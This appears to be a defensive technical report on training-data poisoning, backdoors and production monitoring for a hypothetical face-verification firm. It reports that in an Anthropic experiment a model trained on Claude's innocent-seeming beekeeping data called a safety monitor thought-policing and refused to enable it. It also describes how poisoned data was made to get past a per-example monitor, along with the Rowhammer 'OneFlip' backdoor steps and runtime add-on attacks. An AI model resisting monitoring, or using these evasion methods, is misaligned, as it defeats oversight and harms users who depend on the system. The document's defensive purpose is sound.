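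Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026) reports that each dataset could have up to 5,000 examples and failed if the monitor flagged more than 10% of them or more than 100 in total. The limit for a full-sized dataset was therefore 2%. One successful dataset consisted of questions and answers about a school of natural beekeeping, where the keeper interferes with the hive as little as possible. The model trained on it called a safety monitor a device for policing thought and refused to switch it on. Each answer properly addressed its question, and the harmful pattern appeared only across thousands of them.

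Anthropic deliberately made the contest unfair by letting Claude practice without limit against the provider's own monitor, which a real attacker could rarely do, and by not requiring Claude's data to resemble a real training set. Even so, a monitor that reads each example separately is clearly weak against this kind of attack. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a similar attack using text that looks harmless to human inspectors and safety filters but biases the model trained on it.

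A provider might respond by testing each batch of data as a whole. It would train a trial model on the batch and add the batch to the main dataset if the model showed no bad behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can fail too, because a batch may be harmless alone but harmful when combined with clean data.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of them, answered every question in English. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never in control prompts that mentioned another name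 or none.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. Let *a* be the tendency to answer in German that the model attaches to the task of continuing lists, and *b* the tendency that it attaches to the name Michael. The poisoned examples always contain both, so they teach only that

a + b = 1

Training tends to satisfy this with a = 1 and b = 0, and when Michael later asks for a story, nothing happens. The clean lists contain the task without the name and show no trace of the German instruction, so they add

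a = 0

which leaves b = 1. The model now connects German with Michael, whatever he asks for.

The experiment closest to Larkfield's work used pictures of handwritten digits. The poison was 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled "7". The trained classifier classified 9.8% of other digits with the same patch as sevens. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. The classifier almost never classified digits without a patch as sevens.

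| Experiment | Behaviour with the trigger, poisoned batch without the added clean data | After adding clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists, answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names, answers in a 19th-century style | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a grading test, misaligned answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits with a patch, read as "7" | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The effect has limits. It was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and it disappeared in the German experiment when the researchers removed the name Michael. A different model, given 100,000 poisoned lists, learned to answer in German without any clean data. The kind of clean data also matters. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) put clean answers into examples that did contain the trigger, and this weakened the unwanted behaviour in every setup. A provider can only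 do this if it knows the trigger.

For Larkfield, this means a trial on one supplier's pictures proves little. Larkfield should test a model trained on the complete mixture, and repeat the tests whenever the mixture changes, even if the new pictures are clean. To investigate a supplier, it can train one version with that supplier's pictures and another without them, keeping everything else the same, and look at the cases where their outputs differ.

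### Software and machines

A training program relies on a *runtime*, software that carries out the calculations on the provider's chips. Runtimes accept add-ons from other developers, often to make a particular chip faster, and some of these can read and change the numbers inside the model during training. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious add-on to see what an attacker could do with this access.

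The add-on detected a picture that an accomplice had marked invisibly, and strengthened its effect on the weights. A single poisoned picture, which would otherwise have had almost no effect, was then enough to plant a backdoor that worked more than 97% of the time on three standard image collections. In another attack, the add-on hid the provider's training settings in the finished weights, where the accomplice could read them after the model's release.

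The usual checks did not detect the attack. An audit of the data finds at most one odd picture, and a signature on the add-on confirms who published it but not what it does to the model. Five malware scanners detected nothing. The attack works only if the provider installs the add-on, and some runtimes give add-ons much less access than the one that Rahaman and colleagues mainly used. But developers routinely install such packages, and the paper cites LiteLLM, a tool for working with language models, as one that attackers have already compromised.

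Most intruders will not need anything so ingenious. Brett Hawkins tests companies' security for IBM by attacking their systems with their permission. In *Becoming the trainer*, he draws on this work to describe several routes into training systems, all of which begin with valid login details. In one case, the attackers reached a data scientist's computer after a phishing email and used the credentials they found there to open the scientist's online notebook, a document that mixes notes with working code. The notebook contained, in plain text, the password to the server where the company kept its models.

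In other cases the testers found login details in shared folders or public code repositories. They used one set to change the training code, which the training system then fetched and ran automatically. They also replaced a stored model with one that carried malicious code. This required write access to the general storage service but only read access to the machine-learning service, so a company could guard the machine-learning service carefully and still have its model replaced through the storage service.

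Hawkins' replacement models contained malicious code meant to take over the computer that loaded them, and malware scanning may catch such code. But an intruder with the same access to Larkfield's storage could upload altered weights without malicious code, like the ones that confused Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson.

### People

Some attackers are insiders who already have access to the company's systems. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August. Its statement, quoted in English in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, said that the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. The intern worked on the commercial technology team, and ByteDance informed the intern's university and industry associations.

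Other claims about the case are disputed. According to TechNode (2024), people online claimed the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics chips and cost millions of dollars. ByteDance called this exaggerated and said its online services and other commercial projects were unaffected. According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*, the company also denied losing more than $10 million and said its large language models were unaffected. Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, still presents the $10 million figure as fact in its headline.

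ByteDance confirmed an attempt to disrupt training, and nothing in the reports suggests that the intern planted a backdoor. Disruption is easier to notice than a backdoor because somebody eventually asks why the training isn't working, whereas an insider planting a backdoor would try to make the run look successful. Too few details have been published to tell which control would have stopped the intern, but the case does show that someone in a junior, temporary post can have enough access to harm training done in-house.

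### Six controls in working order

No single measure covers the data, the software and the staff, and each of the six below leaves a gap. They are listed in the order a provider would use them.

| Control | An attack it stops | An attack it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Record the source and date of all data | Someone slips in pictures of unknown origin | A trusted supplier delivers poisoned pictures |
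| Fix the dataset with a hash | An intruder changes labels after the review | Poison was there before the provider made the hash |
| Separate the training environment | An intruder moves from an office laptop to the training machines | Staff install a malicious add-on there themselves |
| Require two people to approve changes | One employee, or one stolen account, alters the training code | Two employees conspire, or the second overlooks the harm |
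| Sign the finished weights | An intruder replaces the stored model | The model learned a backdoor before anyone signed it |
| Keep earlier checkpoints | A saboteur ruins or deletes a training run | The data contained poison from the first day |

**Source and date.** Larkfield should record who supplied each picture, when it arrived and who labelled it, and refuse pictures that lack this record. Suppose it learns in September that a supplier employed a dishonest labeller from March to May. With the record, it can find the affected pictures and every model trained on them, remove the pictures and retrain those models from scratch. Without the record, it would have to discard the supplier's whole collection or risk keeping the affected pictures. Continuing to train the old model on clean pictures would take less computation than starting again, but Souly and colleagues found that this weakens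 a backdoor only slowly.

**Hashes.** Once staff have reviewed the data, a program computes a hash of the complete dataset, including the labels. The training program recomputes the hash before training and stops if the result differs, as it will if anyone has changed even one label. Larkfield has to store the hash where the people who can edit the data cannot change it, or an intruder could replace both. It should hash the pictures themselves and not just a list of web addresses, because a website's owner can change the picture at an address. A single hash of the final mixture also identifies which combination the company tested, which matters given Clarke and colleagues' findings.

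**Separation.** The training machines should have their own accounts and no email, web browsing or open internet connection. They should get software only from an internal store of versions the staff have approved. Passwords should expire quickly and never appear in notebooks or code. The live servers should be able to read the finished model but not change it. This restriction has to cover the underlying storage service too, because Hawkins' team got in there.

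An add-on like the one in *(A)iSpy* can work under all these restrictions, since it needs no internet connection and can carry stolen information out in the weights. Larkfield's best protection is to install very few add-ons. For those it needs, engineers can run a short stretch of training twice from the same starting point, with and without the add-on, and compare the resulting weights. Small differences from rounding are normal, but larger differences need investigating. This test would miss an add-on that activates only on a marked picture, unless the chosen stretch included that picture.

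A second person should have to approve changes to the training code, the list of datasets, the versions of all software and the threshold ε, as well as the release of the finished model. The system has to enforce this rule, even for administrators, because a saboteur will ignore a rule that exists only on paper. An intern at Larkfield could experiment freely on copies but could not change a run that leads to a live model. In a small company, the hard part is finding a second person who understands the change well enough to object. If only two engineers can read the training code, the company will be tempted to let one approve their own work during the several weeks a year when the other is on holiday.

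**Signatures.** After the final tests, Larkfield signs the weights together with the threshold and the code that uses them. The secret key should be kept in a separate device that signs without revealing the key and that the training machines can't reach. Each live server checks the signature before loading the model and refuses to start if the check fails. The signed package should also include the dataset's hash and the list of software used, so that an investigator can later trace what went into the model. A check at loading can't detect later changes in the server's memory, so the provider also needs a way to check the weights while the model runs.

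**Checkpoints.** A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. If Larkfield saves one every six hours during a ten-day run, it loses at most six hours of work when staff notice sabotage at once. If they take three days to notice, it loses about three days of work. The training accounts should be able to add checkpoints but not delete or overwrite them, since a saboteur could otherwise remove them too. Larkfield should also keep each earlier released model. If the bad pictures arrived in March, clients can use the February version while the company trains a replacement, provided that the old version is still accurate enough and the source record has the right dates.

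### Customer pictures that come back into training

Larkfield's live checks are an attractive source of training data because they show the phones, passports and lighting that the model has to handle, and the company receives 100,000 a day at no extra cost. But they are also the only part of the training data that any fraudster can contribute to, by trying to pass a check.

The worst way to use them would be to treat the model's answers as labels. At an error rate of 2%, 60,000 of the three million labels added in a 30-day month would be wrong. Some of these errors would be impostors the model had accepted, and the next version would be trained to treat each impostor and victim as the same person. A fraudster who found a disguise that worked could use it under many names, and each success would help train the model to accept it.

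If its contracts and privacy law allow it to reuse the pictures, Larkfield should use only those from its audit sample of 500 cases a day. People have checked these cases, so the labels no longer come from the model. The sample is also random and includes only one check in 200, so an attacker who submits 250 doctored pairs in a month can expect one or two of them to reach the training data. Getting 250 in would take about 50,000 submissions, half the checks Larkfield handles in a day, and that many from one source should be hard to overlook. The protection depends on nobody outside being able to predict or influence which cases the auditors receive.

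The drawback is a much smaller dataset, with 15,000 cases a month instead of three million. That may be enough for a model already trained on ten million pairs to learn about a new phone camera, but not about a rare type of passport. Larkfield could buy or commission pictures to fill such gaps. If auditors picked out useful-looking live cases instead, an attacker could get a doctored picture into the training data by making it look useful.

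Auditors will also make mistakes, and a good impostor may fool both them and the model. Larkfield should hold the pictures back for perhaps 60 days, so that it can use victims' complaints to correct the labels before training the model on them. The delay would make the model adapt to new cameras two months later. It would not stop a doctored picture with a correct label, which an auditor would pass because the two faces belong to the same person.

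Customer pictures should go through the same controls as bought ones, with the client's name recorded as the source and a new hash for every retraining. Larkfield should also limit how much any new client account can contribute, since a criminal may have opened it. It needs to keep some of the audited cases out of training so that it has recent pictures for a fair test of the new version before release.

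## Setting a baseline and alarms

Larkfield first records how a new model performs in the test before release, but live traffic soon drifts away from the test pictures. To notice when the model gets worse, the company has to choose what to measure, record what is normal, and decide how large a change should make someone investigate.

### What to measure

Only the reference set and the audits measure accuracy directly. The other figures are indirect signs of it, but most are quicker or cheaper to collect.

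| Measurement | What it needs | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the reference set | Secret pairs of pictures with known answers | Within minutes | Covers only the cases someone chose |
| Audited error rate | People to check 500 random cases a day | The next day | So few cases that the rate jumps about |
| Share of each decision | A count of acceptances and rejections | At once | Changes whenever the customers change |
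| Confidence scores | The distance between the two faces in each check | At once | A model can be confidently wrong |
| Input statistics | Brightness, picture size, phone model, type of document | At once | Many changes do no harm |
| Complaints | A way for clients and victims to report errors | Days to months | Most errors never lead to one |

The face matcher should give the same answer every time it compares the same two pictures. Larkfield can therefore store the exact distance the model computed for each pair in the reference set and compare it with today's. Any change larger than a rounding difference means something in the system has changed, even if accuracy is the same. This comparison doesn't work for a chatbot, because its answers vary from one run to the next.

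The reference set has to go through the same servers as customers' pictures. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong type of server. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests. Users had complained since early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company's evaluations did not detect the fault. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

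Larkfield's audits would probably miss a fault of that size too. If 0.8% of checks went to a faulty server that got half of them wrong, the 500 audited cases would include about four from that server, which would add about two errors. Running a reference set through each server separately would show the fault immediately.

Complaints are slow and biased. Rao and colleagues quote a practitioner who expected that people would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them. At Larkfield, rejected customers may complain within minutes, but an impostor who gets through won't complain at all. Still, complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. In spring 2026, three changes made Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company began investigating complaints in early March,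 and its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. One of the changes, an instruction to write shorter answers, had passed several weeks of internal testing. The company removed it after one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

### Grading a chatbot's answers

Larkfield's chatbot writes free text, so software can't simply compare its answers with a list of correct ones. Providers often take a sample of live answers and have a second language model mark each one right or wrong. This grader makes mistakes of its own, and they distort the score in a predictable way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the distortion with the formula

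p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀)

where θ is the chatbot's true accuracy, p is the share of answers the grader marks right, q₁ is the share of right answers it recognises as right, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it recognises as wrong.

Suppose the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and the grader marks 90% of right answers as right and 70% of wrong answers as wrong. The chatbot's measured score will be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%. If its true accuracy falls to 85%, the measured score falls only to 81%. An alarm set to go off at a four-point drop would not go off, because the five-point drop in accuracy lowers the score by only three points.

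People can estimate q₁ and q₀ by grading some of the same answers. Solving the formula for θ then gives a corrected score:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The correction makes the score right on average but less certain. If people grade 200 random answers and find 180 right, the corrected score is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, however many answers the grader marks. The 200 human grades alone are uncertain by about 4 points, so Larkfield would do better without this grader. By Lee and colleagues' formula, when 90% of answers are right, a grader helps only if it recognises at least about 93% of the right answers and 93% of the wrong ones. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was good enough to beat human grading alone, though one was on an easier benchmark.

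Another method starts from the human grades and uses the grader only to adjust them:

estimate = H + λ·(G_all − G_sample)

H is the human score on the sample, G_sample is the grader's score on the same answers, and G_all is the grader's score on a much larger set of answers. The weight λ is close to zero for a poor grader, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this method gave usable margins of error in a test where the first correction gave margins too wide to be informative. Lee and colleagues object that the method can be biased if the chatbot's accuracy has changed since people graded the sample. Larkfield can largely avoid this by having people grade a new sample from each period it measures.

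It should also draw a new one whenever the chatbot's supplier updates the model, because a grader may judge one model well and another poorly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured graders by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same correction for two models gave a confident but wrong result about which was better.

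### How much the error rate varies by chance

Larkfield's auditors will find about 10 errors in 500 cases when the true rate is 2%, but rarely exactly 10. The usual measure of this variation is the *standard error*, which for an error rate p and n audited cases is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With an error rate of p = 0.02 and n = 500 audits a day, the standard error is 0.63 percentage points, or about 3.1 errors a day. Two days with 7 and 13 errors are therefore quite normal. Quadrupling the audits to 2,000 a day would only halve the standard error.

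The baseline is an estimate too. After one week, Larkfield has 3,500 audited cases and knows its normal error rate to within about half a percentage point. After 60 days, it has 30,000 cases and knows the rate to within 0.16 points. If the first week's estimate were 2% but the true rate were 2.2%, an alarm designed to go off falsely about once a year would do so about three times a year.

A baseline from a period with a fault will make the fault look normal. Larkfield should leave out days with known problems and look closely at the errors on the remaining days. It should keep the baseline fixed until it deliberately changes the model. If it always compared today with the last 30 days, a slow decline would lower the baseline too. Separate baselines for wrongly accepted impostors and wrongly rejected customers also help, since a fall in one could hide a rise in the other in a combined error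 rate.

There is no official threshold to copy. In a March 2026 NIST publication, Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds as an area with too little work. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 participants from government, companies, universities and civil society. They report that practitioners wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The barriers they list include the shortage of true answers, the difficulty of detecting drift and the cost of tracking performance over long periods.

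The publication collects experts' views and does not test any method, so it doesn't show which alarm would work best for Larkfield. It focuses on generative AI such as chatbots, although it presents its ideas as relevant to other models too. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For Larkfield's audits it can't, because 500 cases a day is about 21 an hour, and these contain 0.4 errors on average, which would make an hourly alarm nearly useless.

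### Two alarms for the same fault

Suppose a software update crops some pictures badly and the error rate rises from 2% to 3%. Larkfield now makes 1,000 extra errors a day.

The simplest alarm is a fixed threshold. Factories have long used one version, the *p chart*, to plot the share of faulty items in each batch. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, from the manual of a statistics program, explains how to set the chart's limits at a chosen multiple of the standard error above and below the normal rate. With a multiple of three, Larkfield's upper limit is 10 + 3 × 3.13, or 19.4 errors, so the alarm goes off at 20 or more.

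If the error rate is still 2%, the probability of 20 or more errors in a day is 0.31%, or about one false alarm every 320 days. At 3%, the auditors expect 15 errors a day, and the probability of at least 20 is 12%. Larkfield therefore makes about 8,200 extra errors on average before the alarm goes off, and there is a 16% chance that it does not go off for two weeks.

The fixed threshold forgets each day as soon as it is over. Five days in a row with 16 errors would be strong evidence of a fault, but none of them would set it off. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence:

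S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of errors on day t, and S_t is a running total that starts at zero. Each day S_t rises by the number of errors above k or falls by the number below k, but it never goes below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later fault. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a limit h. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the same formula for measurements expressed in standard deviations, and adds a second sum to detect falls.

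Larkfield has to choose k and h. According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best k lies halfway between the normal level and the level one wants to detect. Here that is 12.5, which Larkfield can round up to 13. A higher h means fewer false alarms but slower detection. With h = 8, a bad spell might look like this:

| Day | Errors found | Change (errors − 13) | Running total S |
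|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 17 | +4 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | −1 | 4 |
| 4 | 18 | +5 | 9, alarm |

No day in the table reaches 20 errors, so the fixed threshold would have missed all four. The two alarms compare as follows over the long run:

| | Fixed threshold, 20 errors | Cumulative sum, k = 13, h = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms at 2% | 320 days | About 420 days |
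| Average time to detect a rise to 3% | 8.2 days | About 4.9 days |
| Extra errors before the alarm | About 8,200 | About 4,900 |

The cumulative sum is better on both counts and uses the same audits, but its advantage disappears for large faults. If the error rate jumped to 6%, the fixed threshold would trigger an alarm on the first day 98% of the time, and the cumulative sum about 95%. Larkfield could run both and accept up to two false alarms a year.

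More audits would also help. With 2,000 audits a day, a fixed threshold of 59 errors would catch the rise to 3% on more than half of days, again with about one false alarm a year. But Larkfield would have to pay for four times as much human checking, so it should try the better chart first.

These figures assume 500 audits every day. If auditors check only 300 cases on a public holiday, a threshold of 20 is far too high, and the equivalent would be 14. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) recommends adjusting the limits as conditions change, usually using simulation, to keep the false-alarm rate constant.

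A provider can also simulate faults to choose the limit, h. *KAISEN* (2026) did this for models that predict patients' risk of 16 diseases, with 48 runs for each limit. Doubling the limit from four to eight standard deviations reduced false alarms from 59 to 11. But the chart detected the fault in 38 runs instead of 41, and the median delay in those runs rose from zero to two monitoring periods. The higher limit makes sense if each false alarm takes hours to investigate, but not if a missed fault would let in impostors.

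### Testing for a change in the inputs

Metrics that can be calculated without knowing the correct answer are available for every check, not just the audited ones, so changes in them may show up within hours.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares two collections of numbers, such as the face distances from a normal day and those from today. For every possible value z, it works out what share of each collection lies at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between these shares:

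D = max over z of | F_baseline(z) − F_today(z) |

If nothing has changed, D for two large collections of n and m numbers exceeds 1.95 × √(1/n + 1/m) in only about one test in a thousand. This limit is 2.8 percentage points with 10,000 checks from each day and 0.9 points with 100,000.

Suppose 10% of customers buy a phone with a new camera, and the share of their distances below some value falls from 60% to 40%. The overall share then falls by 2 points, which the test would flag with 100,000 checks but not with 10,000. Yet all those distances may still be well below the threshold ε, in which case the model's decisions haven't changed.

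The test also assumes that normal days differ only by chance, but Sunday's users are not the same people as Monday's, so with 100,000 checks the test may raise an alarm almost every day. Larkfield should compare Mondays with Mondays, record D for a few months of normal days, and set the limit from those values instead of the formula.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an influential early comparison of such tests in *Failing Loudly*. They altered handwritten digits and small photographs by adding noise, rotating them or removing some of one class, and measured how often each test detected the change. Testing the classifier's scores for each possible answer worked better than testing the raw pictures. With 10,000 pictures, running a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each score detected 79% of the changes. A chi-squared test on the final decisions alone, which compares the share of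 each decision with the expected share, detected 57%. Larkfield should therefore monitor the distances as well as the acceptance rate.

Changes were harder to detect when they affected fewer pictures. From 1,000 pictures, the best method detected a change 84% of the time if it affected every picture, but 54% of the time if it affected only 10% of them. Using 10,000 pictures raised the lower rate only to 66%. The researchers warned that they had not designed their approach to withstand attackers, who can try to keep the monitored figures normal.

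Their tests even flagged a difference between the official training and test pictures in the standard collection of handwritten digits, which are supposed to be alike. The sixes slanted differently in the two sets, but this didn't make the classifier less accurate. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes a general trade-off between methods based on errors, which need the correct answers, and methods based on inputs, which may flag changes that don't affect performance.

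Rabanser and colleagues suggested a way to tell harmful changes in the inputs from harmless ones. A second model learns to distinguish old inputs from new ones, and people then label the cases it scores as most likely to be new. If the main model gets many of these wrong, the change is harmful. Larkfield could send 100 such cases to its auditors after an alarm, but it would have to exclude them from the audited error rate because that rate must come from a random sample.

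### Estimating errors without true answers

Newer methods try to raise an alarm only when a change harms accuracy. One approach uses the model's confidence. Larkfield can convert each distance into a probability that the answer is right and check these probabilities against audited cases. If answers with 90% confidence really are right 90% of the time, the model is *calibrated*, and

estimated error rate = 1 − average confidence

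A fall in average confidence from 98% to 97% would then suggest, without anyone checking a picture, that errors had risen from 2% to 3%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) improves the estimate by calibrating each class separately, and finds that combining several confidence measures works best. A related method, *Suitability Filter* (2025), tests whether accuracy on a customer's unlabelled data has fallen below accuracy on the provider's labelled test data.

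The weakness is that a fault can also damage the calibration. If badly cropped pictures make strangers look alike, the model may become more confident as its accuracy falls. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that several sources of change can occur together in live use, and an estimate that allows for only one of them can be inaccurate.

Another approach is to monitor disagreement between versions of a model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, replaced a model's last layer with one that can produce many slightly different versions of its answers. The versions tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on those where the main model is likely to fail. To get a baseline, they measured how often the most divergent version disagreed with the main model on normal data held back from training,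 and repeated this many times. In use, the alarm goes off when disagreement exceeds a level that only 10% of the normal samples reached.

With 50 pictures, this method detected a harmful change in small photographs 74% of the time, compared with 12% for a test on the model's scores. For images of tissue from a different hospital, the figures were 99% and 87%. On records of heart patients, the method averaged 69%, but results varied widely between runs, and an older method reached 82%. In another test, a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 stayed accurate on later ones, and the method correctly raised few alarms.

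A false-alarm rate of 10% is acceptable in an experiment, but a daily test at that rate would give Larkfield 36 false alarms a year. The company would need a stricter limit, and would detect fewer real faults from the same number of pictures, although it has far more than 50 pictures to work with.

Larkfield already has some true answers, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on estimates. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the model's predictions as stand-in answers for unlabelled cases and corrects their bias with a small number of true answers. This method can guarantee a limit on false alarms, which methods without true answers can do only if they assume the model is calibrated. It would suit Larkfield better than using predictions or true answers alone, as long as the 500 audited cases remain a random sample.

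### The cost of watching many figures

Software makes it easy to track the error rate, decision shares, brightness and dozens of other figures for every client, country and phone model. Suppose Larkfield checks 200 figures every hour and sets each alarm so that it goes off falsely once in a thousand checks:

200 × 24 × 0.001 = 4.8

The company would get about five false alarms a day, or 1,750 a year. They would sometimes come in bursts with a single harmless cause, such as a popular new phone that shifts 30 figures at once. People who receive false alarms every day soon stop investigating them properly.

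Larkfield could raise the threshold for every alarm. The *Bonferroni correction*, which Rabanser and colleagues used to combine their tests, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep false alarms to one a year across all 200 figures, each check could raise a false alarm only once in 1.75 million times. For a figure that follows a bell curve, the limit would move from about 3.1 standard errors above normal to 4.9. A fault would have to be more than 50% larger to cross that limit, so Larkfield would have fewer false alarms but miss smaller faults.

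It is better to let only a few figures set off an alarm. Larkfield could choose five, for example the cumulative sums for each of the two kinds of error, the reference set, the acceptance rate and the face distances. If it checks each one once a day, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm per check, the five together would produce about two false alarms a year. The reference set has little random variation, so Larkfield can also run it every few minutes without adding many false alarms. The other 195 figures can go on a screen that engineers consult after an alarm. A change confined to one phone model or one client may lead them straight to the cause.

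## Which attacks performance figures reveal and which they miss

An attack changes an average only in proportion to the share of cases it affects. If an attack touches a share s of Larkfield's checks, and the model gets a fraction a of those wrong instead of the usual p, the overall error rate rises by

d = s · (a − p)

An attack that makes the model fail on 1,000 checks a day raises the rate by about one percentage point, while one that causes five failures a day raises it by 0.005 points. The rate doesn't weight failures by harm, so five stolen business accounts count the same as five customers who have to take another selfie.

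To see a rise with reasonable confidence, Larkfield's auditors need it to be at least three standard errors. Setting d equal to 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n) and solving for the number of audited cases gives

n = 9p(1 − p) / d²

An attack half the size therefore takes four times as many audits to detect. For a rise from 2% to 3%, n is 1,764, or about three and a half days at 500 audits a day. This estimate is rough, because it assumes that Larkfield knows its normal rate exactly, and because even after n audits the measured rate has only about an even chance of being over the line. But it is close to the five days that the cumulative-sum alarm takes to detect the same rise.

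### One flipped bit, two outcomes

Whether performance figures reveal a change to the model depends much more on how many answers the change affects than on its size. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, and a program that repeatedly reads one row of cells can disturb the next row and flip a bit there, a technique known as *Rowhammer*.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, used Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card running five image classifiers. They found eight bits they could flip and tried four of them on the classifiers' weights. Two fell on the top bit of the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale, and flipping it multiplied a single weight by 65,536. In the worst of 50 attempts with each bit, this cut one classifier's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. The other two fell on minor digits, and the same classifier's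 worst score was 80.24%.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, wanted a backdoor instead of a wreck, so they chose the bit more carefully. Their attack, OneFlip, has three steps:

1. Search the model's last layer for a weight that one flip would raise to a little over 1, for example from 0.75 to 1.5, with almost no effect on ordinary pictures.
2. Compute a trigger pattern that makes the neuron feeding that weight respond very strongly, say with 10 instead of 0.1. The neuron then adds 10 × 1.5 = 15 to the score of the answer the attacker wants.
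3. Flip the bit in the live server's memory and submit pictures with the trigger.

Over four image collections, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.06 percentage points.

At Larkfield, the first kind of flip would set off every alarm within a day. A loss of 0.06 points would cause 60 extra errors a day, but the auditors would need 490,000 cases, or 2.7 years, to detect it. Larkfield has a better chance of detecting it with its reference set, because a changed weight in the last layer would probably shift some pairs' distances away from the stored ones. The company must have recorded those distances before the attack, however, and a backdoor from training would go unnoticed because it would already be in the baseline.

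Both attacks require the attacker to run a program on the machine that holds the model, and OneFlip also requires a copy of the weights, as Li and colleagues explain. Lin and colleagues switched off the card's error correction, which would have repaired single flips, and two other cards they tested had no flips. *ROBBIN* (2026) calls existing backdoor attacks of this type unreliable because hammering also flips bits the attacker did not choose, and one stray flip in an exponent can ruin the model. It sets out to design an attack that allows for each chip's stray flips.

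### Attacks on many checks at once

Crude poisoning is the easiest attack to detect. If bad labels raise the error rate from 2% to 6%, the tests before release should reveal the increase. If they don't, the first day's audits almost certainly will.

Larkfield can't tell from the alarm whether it has been attacked. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning in networks of connected devices, ran a drift detector on models under attack. Only a small share of the detector's alarms coincided with poisoning, and the study warns against treating drift as proof of an attack. Larkfield's staff should therefore expect most alarms to have an innocent cause, though an attacker would benefit from that assumption.

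Suppose a criminal group enables mass evasion by selling a face-swapping tool that gets 1,000 impostors a day past the face matcher. The error rate rises by one percentage point, and the audits show the increase within a week. If the tool gets only 200 a day through, the auditors need to review 44,100 cases to detect it, which takes 88 days. By then the model has accepted about 17,600 impostors.

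Statistics on the inputs are available for every check, but they may not reveal an attack. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on fraud models, points out that fraudsters adapt their behaviour to look like legitimate customers. The inputs then match the baseline while the model's decisions get worse.

### One group or one person

An attacker can also poison the training data so that the model fails mainly on one group. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of attack. It needs no trigger, because the model errs on the group's unaltered inputs.

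Suppose 1,000 of Larkfield's daily checks involve one country's passports, and poisoning raises their error rate from 2% to 22%. This adds 200 errors a day, so detecting the attack from the overall error rate would again take 88 days of audits. But about five of the 500 daily audits involve these passports, which makes 35 a week. Auditors would find about eight errors in those 35 instead of the usual one, so counting that country's errors separately would reveal the attack in about a week.

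It is hard to know which groups to count. Larkfield can separate its figures by country, client and phone model, though this produces more false alarms, but an attacker can target a group that doesn't match any of those categories. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes a way to choose the target by clustering examples according to the model's internal representation of them. At Larkfield, such a group might be people whose faces the model represents similarly, and no column in the company's records would identify them. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, no defence against these attacks is possible.

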